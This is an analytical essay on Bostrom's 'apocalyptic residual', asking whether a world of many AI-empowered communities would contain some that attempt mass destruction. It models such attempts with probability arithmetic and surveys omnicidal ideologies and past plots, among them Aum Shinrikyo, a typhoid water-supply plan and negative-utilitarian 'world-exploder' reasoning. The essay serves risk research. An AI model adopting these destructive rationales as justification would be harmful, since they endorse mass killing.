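# The apocalyptic residual: would some of many AI-empowered communities attempt mass destruction, and could they be changed or only contained?

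## What is the apocalyptic residual?

The apocalyptic residual is the set of people and groups who would destroy civilization if they had the means, even at great cost to themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in an argument about technologies that could put mass destruction within reach of almost anyone. He argues that human character varies so much that some small fraction of people would still choose an action however reckless, immoral or self-defeating it was.

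Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been some shade of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that the urn contains at least one. That is, if technology keeps developing, humanity will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it has by then left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

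That phrase is his description of today's world order, which has three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing. None can watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the world has limited capacity for global governance, since it has no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, actors have diverse motives. Many pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few, the apocalyptic residual, "would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves".

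The apocalyptic residual has its own name because its members would accept their own ruin. Law works largely by deterrence, which is inadequate against such people even if the police catch every offender. States already fail to prevent every murder, although nearly everyone condemns murder. Those failures kill only a few people at a time because murderers have limited means.

### The "easy nukes" thought experiment

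Bostrom imagines a different history of the atomic bomb to show what better means of destruction could do. In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a weapon from this idea turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. In Bostrom's version, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object placed between two sheets of glass.

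In this version Szilard realizes he must keep the discovery secret, but he can't. His colleagues won't stop publishing without a reason, and giving them the reason would spread the idea. He might persuade the American government to shut the physics departments, but the students turned away would wonder why, and some would guess right. Confiscating the materials also fails, because metal and old glass are everywhere. Cities begin to be destroyed. In the optimistic ending, people abandon them, give up electricity and glass, and live under continuous monitoring, police raids and the threat of on-the-spot execution for keeping forbidden parts. In the pessimistic ending, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society has declined so far that no one can assemble another bomb.

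In Bostrom's argument about easy nukes, the bombers are nihilists, extortionists, revanchists (people bent on reversing a defeat) and some who merely want to see what would happen. Few of them need to want the end of civilization; an extortionist, for example, wants to be paid. Civilization falls because hundreds of them each destroy a city, without coordinating. The argument therefore relies on a wider group than the definition, whose wording suggests people bent on destroying civilization as a whole. Omnicidal people, who aim to kill all or nearly all human beings, are only part of that wider group. This matters for any attempt at counting, since the people who would blow up one city for their own reasons surely outnumber those who want everybody dead.

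### When a technology is dangerous enough

Easy nukes are the model case of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the actions of the residual make civilizational devastation extremely likely. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people, and as a share of humanity it is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. The Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and output recovered most of that loss within a few years.

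Bostrom sets the bar well below extinction because he wants to know when the default condition becomes bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He presumes that even people deeply suspicious of surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional loss of a whole region.

A weapon that is harder to make can still leave the world vulnerable if it is destructive enough. The world would clearly be vulnerable if anyone could make a portable thermonuclear bomb at home in an afternoon. It might not be if a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to make and the result was a single bulky device of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive, though a well-funded terrorist organization would become more dangerous. But if five such people could, in a year, make a pathogen that kills billions from one release, Bostrom expects that civilization would last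 only a few years, because one successful attempt would be enough.

Rough arithmetic shows why both extremes qualify. A weapon that kills a million people per use would have to succeed about 1,200 times to kill 15 per cent of humanity. Fewer uses would be needed if economic collapse came first, and Bostrom speaks of hundreds of destroyed cities. Such a weapon therefore meets the threshold only if it is so easy to make that hundreds of people separately make and use one. The pathogen has to succeed only once, so it can be much harder to produce and still qualify.

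### Motive and means

Bostrom's apocalyptic residual is the set of people who would cause mass destruction if they could. He distinguishes them from empowered actors, who have the means to cause it, whether or not they would ever use them. Type-1 danger comes from people who are in both groups.

At present the overlap for nuclear weapons looks small. Nine states have them, and no non-state group is believed ever to have had one. Within those states, the empowered set includes more people than those with launch authority, because some officers have been physically able to launch without it. Extortionists, ideologues and curious people all take part in malicious hacking, where the means are common. Some have crippled city services for ransom, although Bostrom grants that far fewer hackers would use a nuclear weapon.

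If *N* people have the means of mass destruction and a share *s* of them would use it, the expected number of willing and able people is *N* × *s*. With *s* at one in a million, a group of ten empowered people has a one in a hundred thousand chance of including a destroyer, while a hundred million empowered people would include an expected hundred. Bostrom finds it plausible that the share in the general population is higher than one in a million. Wider access to the means can therefore turn an almost harmless disposition into a ruinous one, even if people become no more willing to cause destruction.

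The product is only as accurate as the estimate of *s*, and *s* among empowered people may differ from the share in the general population. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens vet their staff, which should lower *s*. But people who want mass destruction also seek out the means, which raises it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, for example, both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

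*s* can also change. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković complains that Bostrom pays little attention to who the members of the residual are. He likens it to the richest 1 per cent, whose membership changes every year, and warns against treating it as a fixed list of villains. He thinks it is more useful to ask which properties and experiences put a person in it. His own candidate is totalitarian rule and ideology, which he offers as a proposal for research, with a novel as his main illustration. Even if that candidate fails, a society can produce more or fewer would-be destroyers where experiences make people into them.

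### An open question, and four ways out

None of this shows that a black ball exists. Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, but says the evidence doesn't justify any confidence that it is false. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, approves of leaving the question open, since a question can be worth asking before anyone can answer it. He also names a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that any set of capabilities is extremely unlikely to make ruin near-inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition.

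Intuition is a poor guide to which weapons are possible. Nielsen recalls Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy and declared, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. It sounds absurd that bringing two inert lumps of metal together quickly could level a city, unless one knows the physics. The example is limited, though, because most absurd-sounding weapons really are impossible.

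In a later essay, *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen asks how vulnerable the world is, rather than whether it is vulnerable. His answer depends on technology and institutions. The great powers of 1900 could cause enormous mayhem but could not end humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. By 2026, in his judgement, bioengineering has plausibly made world-changing destruction possible for smaller actors at much lower cost. Defences also matter, since whether a given virus starts a pandemic depends in part on the immune systems it meets. Asking how vulnerable the world is seems more useful than making a yes-or-no claim about every possible future technology, which no experiment could settle.

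If the world is vulnerable, disaster still does not follow, because the hypothesis is conditional on technology advancing and the default condition persisting. Bostrom derives four possible ways to stabilize such a world:

1. Restrict technological development, so that nobody acquires the dangerous capability.
2. Ensure that the world no longer holds a large population of actors with the wide range of motives familiar among human beings, for instance by changing what people want.
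3. Establish preventive policing effective enough to stop practically every individual or small group that prepares an act of mass destruction.
4. Establish global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when the stakes are highest.

He thinks the first two have limited promise and looks to the other two for a general solution, but he declines to judge whether such policing and governance would be desirable all things considered.

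### Why many communities raise the question

The second option, narrowing the range of human motives, conflicts with the views of thinkers who want to keep that range wide. The philosopher William MacAskill told the Dwarkesh Podcast that people today are "very far away from the moral truth" and should not fix present Western values in place. He observed that if the Nazis had won the war, their heirs would now be congratulating themselves on their moral progress. He calls this danger value lock-in, and Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* quotes him defining it as an event that makes a single value system, or a set of them, persist for an extremely long time. Advanced AI makes lock-in easier because software can be copied exactly and need not die. In a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill warns that those in power could use AI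 to hold their values in place indefinitely.

MacAskill's preferred remedy is to keep many ways of life going at once and let people choose among them. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), he discusses his "morally exploratory world" alongside the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities pursue different visions of the good life, members may leave, and no community may impose its vision on another. His 2022 book proposed charter cities (cities founded with their own institutions) for almost every social structure imaginable, including Marxist and anarchist ones. A reviewer, in Quillette's *the problem with longtermism* (2022), objected that a city full of actual people is not a blank slate for social engineers. That is a fair objection to planned experiments, but it has less force against communities that people start themselves.

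Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen make a related case for variety in a draft paper that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel discusses in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026). They hold that most unusual moral visions are mistaken but a few, like that of the first abolitionists, turn out to be advances. A society that wants those few has to put up with many of the others, though not all of them. Schwitzgebel excludes Nazis in a parenthesis and hopes that people will not disagree genocidally, and MacAskill lists very low catastrophic risk among the things a good society needs, alongside keeping its options open. These advocates of variety already assume that somebody can restrain the worst groups.

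Powerful AI makes that assumption less secure. *The value of moral diversity*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a future in which "powerholders" control such systems. Each additional powerholder raises the odds that somebody pursues a rare and correct moral outlook, but also the odds that somebody is a "destroyer", motivated to wreck a great deal of what is valuable. The second effect matters only if one actor could cause the destruction alone, which Forethought considers rather unlikely. That judgement offers little reassurance about a pathogen released on Earth, because Forethought's examples are cosmic, such as triggering the decay of the vacuum of space, and other powerholders might see those coming.

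An AI-empowered community here means a group that largely governs itself and has advanced AI systems working for its own ends. Such a community could add to the overlap of motive and means in two ways. One member might belong to the residual and use the community's systems for a private purpose, in which case the community's own police would have every reason to intervene. Or the community's purpose might be destruction. Bostrom's categories don't quite fit this second case. He relies on policing within states to deal with individuals and small groups, and on global governance to deal with conflicts of interest between states, but a self-governing community with a destructive creed is both a small group and its own government.

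Whether a future of many such communities would be tolerable therefore depends on two questions. With enough communities, would some inevitably attempt mass destruction? If so, could anyone change what those communities want, or only contain them?

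## Does every large population contain people who would destroy it?

The argument that some communities would attempt mass destruction starts from population size. Bostrom writes that the hundreds of city-bombers in his easy-nukes case almost follow from the law of large numbers, if any randomly chosen person has some small but appreciable chance of wanting such destruction. By that law, the share of a large independent sample that has a trait tends to be close to the trait's probability, so a small chance per person implies a fairly predictable headcount. The chance per person has to be estimated from evidence about people, because the law doesn't provide it.

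Many writers on catastrophic risk accept the reasoning. In *Existential Terrorism*, the terrorism scholars Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people will decide that exterminating humanity is the answer to their problems. They quote the astronomer Martin Rees, who imagines "millions of independent fingers on the button of a Doomsday machine", where one irrational act or one mistake could kill everyone. More recently, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* He worries that many people may have such motives and that, given an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

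### The arithmetic

Let *N* be the number of actors and *p* the chance that each attempts mass destruction in a given year, and suppose for now that they decide independently. The expected number of attempts per year is *Np*. The chance that all of them refrain is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If 10,000 self-governing communities each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of attempting mass destruction, the expected number of attempts would be one a year. The chance of no attempt in a given year would be 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one would be about 63 per cent. Over five years it would pass 99 per cent. Yet any one community would look harmless, because someone who watched it for a century would have a 99 per cent chance of seeing no attempt.

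When *p* is small, the chance of an attempt depends almost entirely on the product *Np*. A hundred communities with the same *p* would produce at least one attempt in about 1 per cent of years. A million communities, each with a hundredth of that *p*, would bring the figure back to 63 per cent.

The same calculation applies to accidents, which need no motive. Torres (2016) imagines a world of 10 billion people in which 500 have access to a button that would destroy everything. If each has a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake, there is a 99 per cent chance that somebody will do so within a decade.

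If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the 10,000 communities produce a success in about 1 per cent of years, and the median wait is 69 years. The number of successes needed to devastate civilization matters even more. With an expected one attacker a year, the chance of twelve or more in the same year is less than one in a billion, so if a weapon needed a dozen separate users to cause that much damage, this world would be fairly safe. Bostrom doubts that anybody can know the required number in advance. If a technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks the true death toll per attacker may be about equally likely to be a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. The number of successful attacks needed could therefore be more than a thousand or only one.

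### Sotos's model of a civilization's lifespan

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019), John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, used this arithmetic to estimate how long a technical civilization can last. He offered the model as an answer to why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations. An earlier paper, *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013), had proposed that every species able to build rockets soon learns to engineer its own genetic chemistry, and destroys itself when some individual designs an omnicidal pathogen. Sotos generalized this idea into a model with two parameters, the number of entities able to end civilization (*E*) and the probability that each one does so in a given year (*P*).

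A civilization survives one year if none of the *E* entities acts, which has probability (1 − *P*)^*E*, and it survives *t* years with probability (1 − *P*)^(*Et*). The median lifespan is the time at which this probability falls to one half, ln 0.5 / (*E* ln(1 − *P*)), or about 0.69/(*EP*) for small *P*. The average lifespan is just under 1/(*EP*). Survival halves with each further median lifespan, so after 80 of them only about one civilization in 10²⁴ remains. That would be few enough to explain why we see no signs of others.

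Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, works through several values for our own civilization:

| Who could end civilization | Number | Annual chance for each | Median lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biologists who know how (hypothetical) | 3,000 | 1 in a million | 231 years |
| The same, ten times as many | 30,000 | 1 in a million | 23 years |
| Authors of five or more articles on genetic techniques, 2008–2015 | about 180,000 | 1 in a million | 3.8 years |
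| People and families with at least $1 billion | 2,755 | 1 in a million | 251 years |
| The same, with one exception | 2,755 | 1 in a million, but 15 per cent for one of them | 4.2 years |

The row for billionaires addresses the objection that a plot would need not only knowledge but also money to hire scientists and buy equipment.

The actors need not be equally dangerous. Sotos shows that one actor with three times the normal *P* counts as three normal actors, as long as no actor's annual chance exceeds about 10 per cent. An actor with a 5 per cent annual chance counts as 50,000 people who each have a one-in-a-million chance. In a world of many communities, the average inclination therefore matters, and a few very dangerous communities can dominate it. In the last row of the table, one billionaire accounts for nearly all the risk.

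The weak point is the value of *E*. Sotos uses publication counts as a stand-in for the ability to make a civilization-ending plague, and grants that there is no clear definition of the knowledge required. As a rough check, if 180,000 people had each had a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilization in every year from 2016 to 2026, civilization would have had about one chance in seven of surviving. Its survival doesn't refute the pair of values, especially since we could only make this calculation in a world where civilization survived, but it suggests that far fewer people had the ability or that those who had it were far less inclined to use it.

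The assumption of a constant annual chance is also questionable, because it treats each year as a fresh draw for every actor. Suppose a community's character were instead fixed at its founding, with one in 10,000 bent on destruction from the start and the rest never becoming so. The danger would then come early, and fifty years without an attempt would be good evidence that no such community exists. With fresh draws, the same record would be much less reassuring, because any community might turn destructive next year. Real communities would be somewhere between the two, since founding creeds last but leaders die and children come to disagree with their parents.

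### Who counts as a member

Any value of *p* depends on what a person must be willing to do to count. Expecting the end of the world is far too weak a test, because it would put tens of millions of Americans in the residual. In a survey described in UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, nearly a third of 1,409 American respondents said they believed the world would end in their lifetime, and people differed over whether to fear or welcome the end. Kallenborn and Ackerman draw the line between passive believers, who prepare themselves for destruction that others will bring, and activists, who think they must bring it about.

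Activists differ in what they would give up. Some might send money anonymously to a destructive project but refuse any greater risk. Others would accept prison or their own death, and a very few would accept the death of the people they love. A rich person willing only to donate could do more harm than a penniless zealot willing to accept all of these losses. Activists also differ in the odds they would accept. Some would act only if they knew their own act would be decisive, while others would give their lives to raise the chance of catastrophe by a percentage point.

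These people differ in how much they want to destroy. Torres observes that most terrorists need humanity to survive, since the Irish Republican Army could not have won Northern Ireland by killing everyone in it. Some anarchists want civilization to collapse but people to survive. Only a small minority want to kill everyone. A moderately powerful weapon that was easy to obtain would make all of these groups potential threats.

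A familiar thought experiment is to ask who would press a button that killed everyone. More people would press the button than would carry out a difficult plot, because a plot takes months or years, and in that time people tire, quarrel, fall in love or think better of it. The gap narrows as the means get easier, so better technology may raise *p* as well as *N*, even if nobody's wishes change.

Bostrom's figure of more than one person in a million falls in the middle of this range, since it counts people whom nothing would deter and who might each destroy a city. One in a million is about 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people. He presents the figure as a judgement, but his easy-nukes argument would hold even if it were much too high. If 300 attackers in 300 cities were enough, the share could be as low as about one in 27 million, so his figure could be 25 times too high without changing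 his conclusion.

### How small can the chance be?

A large *N* does not guarantee that a population contains someone who would destroy it, because *p* may be too small. Height varies among eight billion people, but none of them is four metres tall. Torres illustrates the point with two imaginary worlds, the second more dangerous than the first. In the first, nearly every citizen has access to many world-destroying weapons, but the citizens are peaceful. In the second, only a quarter of the population has access to a single such weapon, but the citizens are psychopaths.

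The philosopher David Thorstad presses this objection hardest. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023) examines the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that engineered pandemics have a 1 in 30 chance of causing an irreversible existential catastrophe by 2100. Ord relies partly on the large-numbers argument that as biotechnology spreads, the pool of people who can use it grows thousands or millions of times larger and so becomes more likely to include someone who wants to kill everyone. Thorstad notes that writers who stress how many future people there might be rarely stress how small a probability can be. A chance of 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰ is as possible as one of 10⁻². He makes this point about a separate estimate, Ord's 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics, but it also bears on the large-numbers argument. If each of 10,000 communities had a 10⁻¹⁰ chance per year of attempting mass destruction,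 an attempt would occur about once in a million years.

Numbers that small look too low for the wish alone, because a handful of people and groups have professed it, as the next section describes. But the *p* that matters for catastrophe is the chance that someone wants destruction, starts work on it, has the skill to finish, escapes notice and ends up with a weapon that works. Fewer people remain after each step. Gizmodo reports that in a 2025 survey of roughly 7,000 American adults, 7.3 per cent had at some time seriously thought about shooting another person, and 0.6 per cent had taken a gun to a particular place intending to do it. The analogy is rough, but about twelve times as many people had considered the act as had gone that far, even though it needs only a gun, which many Americans already own.

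Thorstad objects mostly to the later steps. He says that Ord needs to show that the spread of biotechnology will enable people to cause a catastrophe, but offers evidence of motive and ends the passage with questions instead of an argument. He also rejects the evidence of motive, because Ord's example is Aum Shinrikyo and Thorstad denies that the cult sought to destroy humanity. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed 9,000 scientists at its height, but an expert whom Thorstad quotes concludes that it never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle. A thousand-page study of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, which the US government commissioned in 2014, modelled no outcome worse than 80 million deaths, which is about 1 per cent of humanity and far below Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent.

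One reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that Ord's estimate covers the period to 2100, and that amateur biology may be much more dangerous in 2085 than in 2023. Nobody can have data on 2085, so the lack of empirical support is no surprise. The same reader said that a Soviet programme using 1980s science is a poor guide to one using 2080s science. Another reader thought that evidence could still help, for example by comparing the number of laboratory accidents with the falling cost of reading DNA, and added that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too, but still found Ord's number opaque. Others have objected that Thorstad's talk of expert consensus rests on a few papers.

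These replies seem right that past failures can't set a ceiling on future ability, but they do little to support any particular estimate of the risk, and estimates differ widely. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares forecasts by specialists with forecasts by superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The superforecasters put the annual chance that a genetically engineered pandemic kills everyone at 0.0002 per cent. The specialists put it at 0.0228 per cent, more than a hundred times higher.

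The two groups are closer on smaller disasters, which are a better comparison for Sotos's model because it covers the collapse of civilization as well as extinction. For an engineered pandemic that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters' estimates add up to about 0.013 per cent a year and the specialists' to 0.09 per cent. If those rates held, the median wait would be about 5,300 years on the first estimate and 770 on the second, compared with 3.8 years in Sotos's model with 180,000 authors. The forecasts predate the AI systems of the past three years, and forecasters have no track record on events that have never happened, but a gap of two or three orders of magnitude is hard to explain by timing.

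Uncertainty this wide doesn't make the danger negligible. Suppose there are 10,000 communities and two equally likely possibilities: every community has an annual chance of 1 in 10,000 of attempting mass destruction, or every community has a chance of 1 in 100 million. The overall chance of an attempt in the first year is then about 32 per cent, and almost all of it comes from the first possibility. Reassurance therefore requires confidence that *p* is tiny, and thinking it quite likely is not enough. Thorstad could fairly answer that the even odds need defending as well. He and Ord disagree largely about who has to produce the argument, and on present evidence neither can show that his number is right.

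### Communities that move together

The calculations so far assume that each community decides independently. But real communities copy one another, share religions and media, and suffer the same wars and depressions. If the 10,000 communities belonged to 100 cultures, and all the communities in a culture acted alike, there would be only 100 independent decisions. The annual chance of at least one attempt would fall from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent, but any attempt would involve all 100 communities in a culture.

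Shared shocks have a similar effect. Suppose that in nine years out of ten no community would consider mass destruction, but in the tenth, a year of famine or war, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attempting it. Each community's average risk is the same as before, and the expected number of attempts is still one a year. But the chance of any attempt in a given year is now only about 10 per cent, and a bad year brings ten attempts on average.

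Dependence therefore bunches attacks into fewer years without changing how many to expect in the long run. Whether that helps depends on the weapon. If a single attack can devastate civilization, bunching lengthens civilization's expected life because fewer years have any attack. If devastation takes a dozen attacks in one year, independent communities at this rate would almost never produce enough, but communities that all turn bad together might.

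Attempts at mass destruction may cluster. Bostrom notes that an act becomes an obvious option for everyone once somebody has done it, so the first nuclear attack on a city would raise the chance of a second. And if Ćirković is right that totalitarian rule turns people into would-be destroyers, they will be concentrated in particular places and decades.

### A plot needs people who agree

Kallenborn and Ackerman accept the large-numbers argument for individuals, but they see "a silver lining" in the difficulty of forming a group with the same motive. They think that a lone individual could conceivably gain the means of existential harm, but that a group of at least several people would find it much easier at present. The members of such a group would mostly have to share the motive. People join ordinary terrorist groups out of family obligation, romance or a taste for thrills, but few would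 go along with worldwide destruction for reasons like those. That leaves ideology, which is designed to be shared, but few ideologies could make a whole group want the end of the world. Partly for this reason, they judge existential terrorism extremely unlikely in the near to medium term, though possible in theory.

A simple calculation supports their case. If one leader in a thousand would launch a civilization-ending weapon, a community that entrusts the weapon to a single ruler has a one in a thousand chance of having chosen such a person. If a launch instead requires a majority of five independently chosen leaders, the chance that enough of them would be willing is about one in a hundred million. At Bostrom's rate of one person in a million, a randomly assembled team of five has a 10⁻³⁰ chance of containing only willing people.

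Plotters, however, don't assemble at random. If 8,000 people are willing, they could form 1,600 teams of five. But they would struggle to find one another, since a city of a million holds on average one of them, who would risk exposure each time they approached a stranger. An ideology solves this problem by gathering people around a public doctrine, so recruiters need only look among those who already believe most of it. The five leaders likewise stop being a safeguard if they all rose through one movement, because their decisions are no longer independent.

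The protection Kallenborn and Ackerman describe also depends on plots needing several people. AI may do some of the work that once took a team, a possibility discussed in a later section.

### When the like-minded can gather

If their argument holds, freedom of movement could weaken the protection, though this is an inference that nobody has observed in a world of free communities. Nozick's meta-utopia and MacAskill's exploratory society both rely on people moving to live among others who share their idea of a good life, and people with a destructive idea could do the same.

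Suppose that 8 billion people live in 10,000 communities of 800,000, and that one person in a million is willing to help destroy civilization. If chance alone decides where people live, the average community contains 0.8 of them. About 14 communities would have five or more, and even there they would be strangers to one another. But if people can choose where to live, and a new community's creed attracts one in a hundred of the willing, it gathers 80 of them in a place with its own government, where the police may answer to people who share their aim. The founders would not have to advertise mass killing, because a doctrine that the outside world is corrupt beyond repair might be enough to attract them.

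Several things would limit this. People willing to attempt mass destruction don't all want the same catastrophe. Someone who wants to eliminate humanity for the sake of other species has little in common with someone who expects a chosen few to inherit the planet, so a shared creed would attract only people with compatible aims. A community with an openly hostile doctrine would also be easier to watch than 80 strangers scattered around the world. Members who lose heart could use their right to leave, taking their labour with them and perhaps warning outsiders, but their departure would also remove the people most likely to object.

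Sorting matters in this way only while a plot needs several people. If one person could do the whole job, 8,000 willing people would be roughly as dangerous scattered as gathered, and closing the borders between communities would do little to stop them.

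## Who has wanted to end humanity, and how rare are they?

Real would-be destroyers are harder to find than the 8,000 hypothetical ones, and they want different things. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, asks who would push a "doomsday button" that every citizen could reach. A person who wanted human extinction would have to be willing to die and want everyone else to die too. Suicide bombers and kamikaze pilots don't qualify, because they give their lives so that their own group will survive. North Korea and al-Qaeda don't qualify either, because they want to live and to rule, however many people they might be willing to kill.

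Torres lists five kinds of agent that might deliberately cause a lasting catastrophe: superintelligent machines, rogue states, religious terrorists, ecoterrorists and "idiosyncratic actors", who have private grievances. Torres includes rogue states because they might permanently cripple civilization, not because they want extinction. Torres suspects that idiosyncratic actors are the most numerous. One example is a Colorado welder who lost a zoning dispute, armored a bulldozer and spent more than two hours in 2004 demolishing buildings in the town, apparently taking care to hurt nobody. Others are the two teenagers who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999. Torres thinks they would plausibly have pushed a doomsday button if their hatred of their schoolmates had spread to the whole world, but nobody knows how often hatred spreads like that.

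The button test also leaves out people who matter to Bostrom's argument. A sect that plans to kill nearly everyone but expects its own members to survive is not suicidal, yet it would easily pass his threshold of 15 per cent of humanity dead. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, covers such cases by separating goals from motives, and lists four goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, provoking worldwide violence or a final war, and causing extinction. Goals and motives are largely independent. Two people who grieve for the natural world may want different outcomes, and a religious believer and an atheist may want the same one.

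### Destroying the world to renew it

Kallenborn and Ackerman think that only an ideology could hold an omnicidal group together, and they describe three families of belief that might do so. Followers of one, cathartic utopianism, believe that the present world is so corrupt that it must perish before a better one can begin. In their view, the killing destroys nothing worth keeping. They are certain that the new world will come and be incomparably better, so even billions of deaths matter little to them by comparison. They also believe that the deserving will either survive the cataclysm or pass into a higher form of existence.

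Most people who expect the end of the world are passive believers, who expect God or history to bring it about. In a 2012 Pew poll that Torres cites, 83 per cent of people in Afghanistan and 72 per cent in Iraq expected the Mahdi, the Islamic messiah, to come in their lifetimes. The UFO religion Heaven's Gate acted on its belief, but it harmed only its own members and did not try to cause the end itself. In March 1997, 39 of them killed themselves, believing that a spacecraft behind a passing comet would collect them before the Earth was "recycled".

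Apocalyptic believers become dangerous when they decide that the end of the world depends on them. Aum Shinrikyo, the subject of the next section, is the clearest case. Kallenborn and Ackerman also name the Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord, an American Christian group. When federal agents raided its Arkansas compound in 1985, they found a drum of cyanide that members later said they had intended for city water supplies.

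The Islamic State is harder to classify. In *Agential Risks*, Torres treats it as an apocalyptic movement that sees itself as helping to start the final battle. A few months later, Torres (2016) argued in *Who would destroy the world?* that weapons of total destruction would interfere with its plan for Muslim control of the Middle East. Both may be right, since a movement can preach the end of the world while its leaders govern territory. A group's scripture is therefore an unreliable guide to what it would do with a doomsday weapon.

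### Clearing the planet for other species

Suppose scientists found that the world's wild vertebrates had declined by half in forty years and that a species of cockroach was almost entirely to blame. People would want to exterminate the cockroach. Torres uses this example to show how an extreme environmentalist might reason, because the conservation group WWF did estimate a decline of 52 per cent between 1970 and 2010, and the species responsible is our own. (WWF's figure is an average across the populations it monitors and not a count of animals, but the extremist's argument doesn't depend on the difference.)

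To get from there to killing everyone, the extremist has to believe that a human life is worth no more than any other creature's. Kallenborn and Ackerman trace this belief to Deep Ecology, which rejects putting human beings at the centre of value. Even this belief doesn't necessarily lead to violence. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement thinks the planet would be better off without us and asks people to stop having children, but it rejects violence and coercion.

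Others have gone further in words. In its manifesto, the Gaia Liberation Front calls humanity an alien species and a cancer, and wants it removed from the planet. In 1989 the *Earth First! Journal* printed an appeal for research on a virus that would eliminate human beings and no other species. Its jeering tone makes it hard to know how serious the writer was. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola came close to answering Torres's question in advance. He said that if he had a button that would kill millions, he would press it without hesitating, even if he died too, though killing millions falls well short of extinction.

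A Chicago group of the 1970s called RISE wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small cadre of environmentally enlightened revolutionaries, so it also belongs among the world-renewers. The group went as far as planning an attack, and in January 1972 police arrested two college students over a plan to put typhoid bacteria in Chicago's water supply. The plan might have made many people ill, but it could never have come near the group's goal. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that because the members meant to survive and live on Earth, they also had to rule out any weapon that would make the planet uninhabitable.

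James Lee's act also fell far short of his goal. In 2010 he took hostages in the lobby of the Discovery Channel's building near Washington and demanded programmes that would persuade people to stop having babies. Police shot him dead. Torres thinks Lee would probably have pushed a button that sterilized everyone, but he had only a gun and some explosives.

### Ending suffering by ending life

The third family comes from moral philosophy. Utilitarians judge an action by its effects on everyone's happiness and suffering, and negative utilitarians care only, or mainly, about reducing suffering. In the strong version, happiness has no weight, so the best possible world is one without suffering. Only an empty world qualifies, because a populated one always contains some suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart argued in 1958 that, on this view, anyone able to destroy humanity painlessly would have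 a duty to do so, as a "benevolent world-exploder". He meant this as an objection, since a theory that imposes such a duty is presumably wrong.

Weaker versions may avoid the conclusion. Suppose one unit of suffering counts as much as *w* units of happiness. A future with total happiness *H* and total suffering *S* is then worth *H* − *wS*, so ending it looks like an improvement only if *w* is greater than *H*/*S*. Someone who expects ten times as much happiness as suffering would have to give suffering more than ten times the weight of happiness to favor ending that future.

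Even a believer in strong negative utilitarianism has a reason to hesitate over any real weapon, because a failed attempt would leave survivors in misery. An attempt with probability *q* of killing everyone reduces expected suffering only if *q* times the suffering that extinction would prevent is greater than (1 − *q*) times the suffering that failure would add. Torres therefore expects a negative utilitarian to want a weapon that either kills everybody or does nothing, whereas an enemy of industrial society such as Ted Kaczynski would avoid anything that might consume the biosphere. As of their 2023 article, Kallenborn and Ackerman had seen no non-state actor explicitly adopt strong negative utilitarianism as a platform.

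### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025 a 25-year-old man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself, injuring four people and wrecking the clinic. According to the US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, he believed that nobody should be born without their consent and that non-existence is best.

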